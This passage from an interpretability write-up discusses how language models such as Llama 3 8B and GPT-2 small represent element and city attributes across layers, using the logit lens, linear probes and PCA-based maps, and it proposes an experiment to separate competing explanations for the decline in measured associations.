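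The logit lens gives some evidence about when the model starts preparing its answer. It normalizes a middle-layer activation and applies the vocabulary matrix as if the activation came from the final layer. Middle layers may represent information differently from the final one, so a tuned lens first applies a linear correction trained separately for each layer. With both methods, Lei and Cooper found that the correct number ranked highly only in later layers. As the model continued the magnesium prompt beyond the answer, simple tokens such as spaces and "and" entered the top fifty at earlier layers than "12" did.

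A model may already represent an answer that the logit lens ranks low. In the experiment on capitals, Lv and colleagues applied the lens to the output of the MLP at layer 10 and found a probability of about zero for both the country and its capital. Yet adding that output to the activation made the capital overtake the country. The lens shows when an activation favours a word, but the model may have represented the underlying fact much earlier.

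Lei and Cooper also measured attention from "is" in Llama 3 8B, averaged over the heads in each layer. Attention concentrated on the element and the name of the attribute in the middle layers, but it was more evenly spread in later layers. They interpret this as a shift from specific facts to the wider context.

Their entropy measurements complicate this interpretation. If p_i is the share of attention on token i, the entropy is

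H = −Σ p_i · log(p_i)

and it is highest when all tokens get equal shares. But the researchers report lower entropy in most of the later layers than in the middle ones. One possible explanation is that most late attention goes to the first token and the remainder is spread evenly. With ten tokens, giving 91% to the first and 1% to each of the others produces an entropy of only 0.50, compared with 2.30 for equal shares. Lv and colleagues found that most heads in GPT-2 small's final layer do attend to the first token, from which they copy common words such as "and". If Llama does something similar, the even spread may mean that its late layers take little from the prompt at all.

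The same study found that GPT-2 small's final layer makes the model less confident by favouring common words. Suppressing this effect raised the average probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to 25.93%. But the common words are much the same for every country, so favouring them would have little effect on a linear map.

*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) provides broader evidence that late activations reflect upcoming tokens. In early layers, the angles between activations were unrelated to differences in the models' predictions, but in later layers, activations with similar predictions increasingly pointed in similar directions. If the same pattern holds for the elements, late activations for magnesium and calcium would point in similar directions when the prompt asks for their group, which they share, but not when it asks for their atomic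 numbers, which differ.

The change may be gradual, however. Xu studied seven Pythia models and three from other families in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*. Already in the middle layers, the distances between activations aligned more closely with the directions that affect the output than with random directions, and the degree of alignment depended on model size. It is therefore too simple to divide a model into middle layers that store facts and late layers that determine the output words.

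### How the measurement adds to the decline

Lei and Cooper's linear map uses the 20 principal components with the most variance, whether or not the two requests share them.

Suppose the middle-layer activations have 20 shared directions, each with a variance of 1, and a map predicts them perfectly. Later layers then add ten directions for the answer, each with a variance of 4, without changing the shared ones. PCA limited to 20 directions would keep all ten answer directions and only ten of the shared ones. If the answers to the two requests are unrelated, the map can predict at most 10 of the 50 units of variance that remain. Variance-weighted R² falls from 1 to 0.20, although the model still has all the shared information. The small number of elements would make the measured decline steeper.

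This dilution affects the model's computation as well as the method's measurements. Every layer normalizes the activation before using it, so if the answer grows while the group's signal stays the same size, the signal becomes weaker for the layers that follow. The signal would still be present, but later layers would need larger weights to use it.

PCA also can't explain the drop in the probes' scores, because the probes use the whole activation. The probes have their own weaknesses, including possible leakage between training and test data, but two measurements with different flaws both point to a decline. The evidence that the association weakens is much more reliable than the measured size of the decline.

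### Why attributes stay readable at the entity's own token

Ravfogel and colleagues read attributes of Wikipedia entities from the activations at the entity's name. This worked best at a relative depth of about 0.75 and only slightly less well at the final layer. The decline in the element study occurs at the end of the prompt, so the two results may not conflict.

The element study compares two tokens more directly because it uses the same models and elements for both, although the prompts differ. Beyond a depth of 0.6, probes did better at "Mg", before the prompt had named an attribute, than at "is", after the prompt had asked for an attribute other than the one being probed.

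A likely reason is that the model uses the two tokens differently. In a prompt such as "Mg's atomic number is", later tokens can still attend to "Mg", so keeping magnesium's group there could help if the text goes on to mention it. The same possessive ending also follows every element's name, so preparing for it needn't add much variation between elements. The activation at "is" mainly has to produce the next token, which differs from one element to another.

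In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) observed a similar division in a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", the model must output 8, the number of times "v" appears before the bar. To find out what an activation contains, they trained a second network to generate other inputs that produce nearly the same activation. The activation probably represents what those inputs have in common.

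At the "v" after the bar, the activation contained both the letter and its count. At the colon, which reads from that "v" in the next layer, the count remained but the letter was mostly gone. Patching confirmed that the model's answer depends on this route. So a model can keep information at one token and pass on only the part needed later.

The counting model drops the letter while moving information to the colon, whereas in Llama the unrequested attribute reaches "is" and fades there later. The experiment therefore supports the idea that different tokens keep different information, but it doesn't explain the timing of the decline. Attributes may also fade at the entity's token, only later or more slowly. For instance, the decoder for athletes' sports became much less faithful at that token beyond a depth of about 0.6.

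### Why city and country scores remain correlated

The second apparent conflict concerns the last token itself. The country logits that Peng and colleagues predicted from city logits had an average correlation of 0.89 with the actual ones, even though these scores come from the very end of the network. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Elements | Cities and countries |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Last token of the prompt | Last token of the prompt |
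| Layers | All | Final output only |
| Inputs | 50 elements with known attributes | 10,000 words, mostly without a true answer |
| Attributes | Several pairs, such as atomic number and group | City and country |
| Map predicts | 20 principal components of an activation | 128 country logits |
| Score | R² on new elements | Average correlation on new words |
| Inputs used to fit the map | 40 | 5,000 |

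Part of the difference comes from the metrics, because a correlation of 0.89 is an R² of only about 0.79, and overfitting lowers the element map's score much more. Token position can't explain the difference, because both studies used the last token.

The choice of attributes may matter more. A city usually determines its country, and texts often mention the two together, so support for "Paris" and support for "France" tend to rise together. Because these answer parts are related, a map can stay accurate even if they dominate the final activation. "12" and "2" have no such connection outside magnesium, so if their answer parts grew similarly, the association between atomic number and group would weaken.

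Differences in the inputs probably contribute too. Most words in the city study have no correct answer for the model to recall, whereas the element map depends on differences between 50 real entities that the model has learned well.

The city study also doesn't show whether the association weakened with depth, because Peng and colleagues fitted their map only to the final output. The association could have been even stronger in the middle layers. Settling this would require measuring both kinds of pair at every layer with the same method. If related answers keep the association from weakening, atomic number and atomic mass should remain closely linked near the output, while atomic number and group should not.

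### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing comparisons change several things at once. Question prompts differ from continuation prompts in their wording, their final token and the next word of the reply. A better experiment would vary the requested attribute and the next word independently.

The prompt could begin with "Reply with the number only" or "Reply in a full sentence". It would then ask for magnesium's group or its atomic number and end with "Answer:". This gives four conditions with the same final token. The researcher would check that the model follows the instruction, then study how the activation at the colon represents the group in each condition.

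R² should not be the only measure. The reverse probe described earlier, which predicts the activation from known attributes, could estimate how much of the activation's variance comes from the group, both in absolute terms and as a share of the total. All prompts about the same element would have to stay together in either the training or the test data.

| Result in the late layers | Explanation it supports |
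|---|---|
| The group's variance shrinks after a request for the atomic number, whichever word comes next | Selection |
| Elements in the same group form tighter clusters when the group is the next word | Sharpening |
| The group's variance shrinks before a full sentence, even after a request for the group | Wording |
| The group's variance and arrangement stay the same, but R² falls | Measurement |

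More than one of these results could occur, and the four conditions would help show how much each explanation contributes. Sharpening would be a convincing cause only if it also began at the same layers as the decline in the linear map.

The researcher could then restore the group's signal in a late layer to its middle-layer strength. If the linear map recovers and the model still answers "12", the model doesn't need to weaken the group's signal to answer correctly. If the model starts to answer "2", weakening the signal helps it avoid giving the wrong attribute. Fifty elements allow only rough estimates, so the test would be worth repeating with countries, which are more numerous and have both closely and loosely related attributes.
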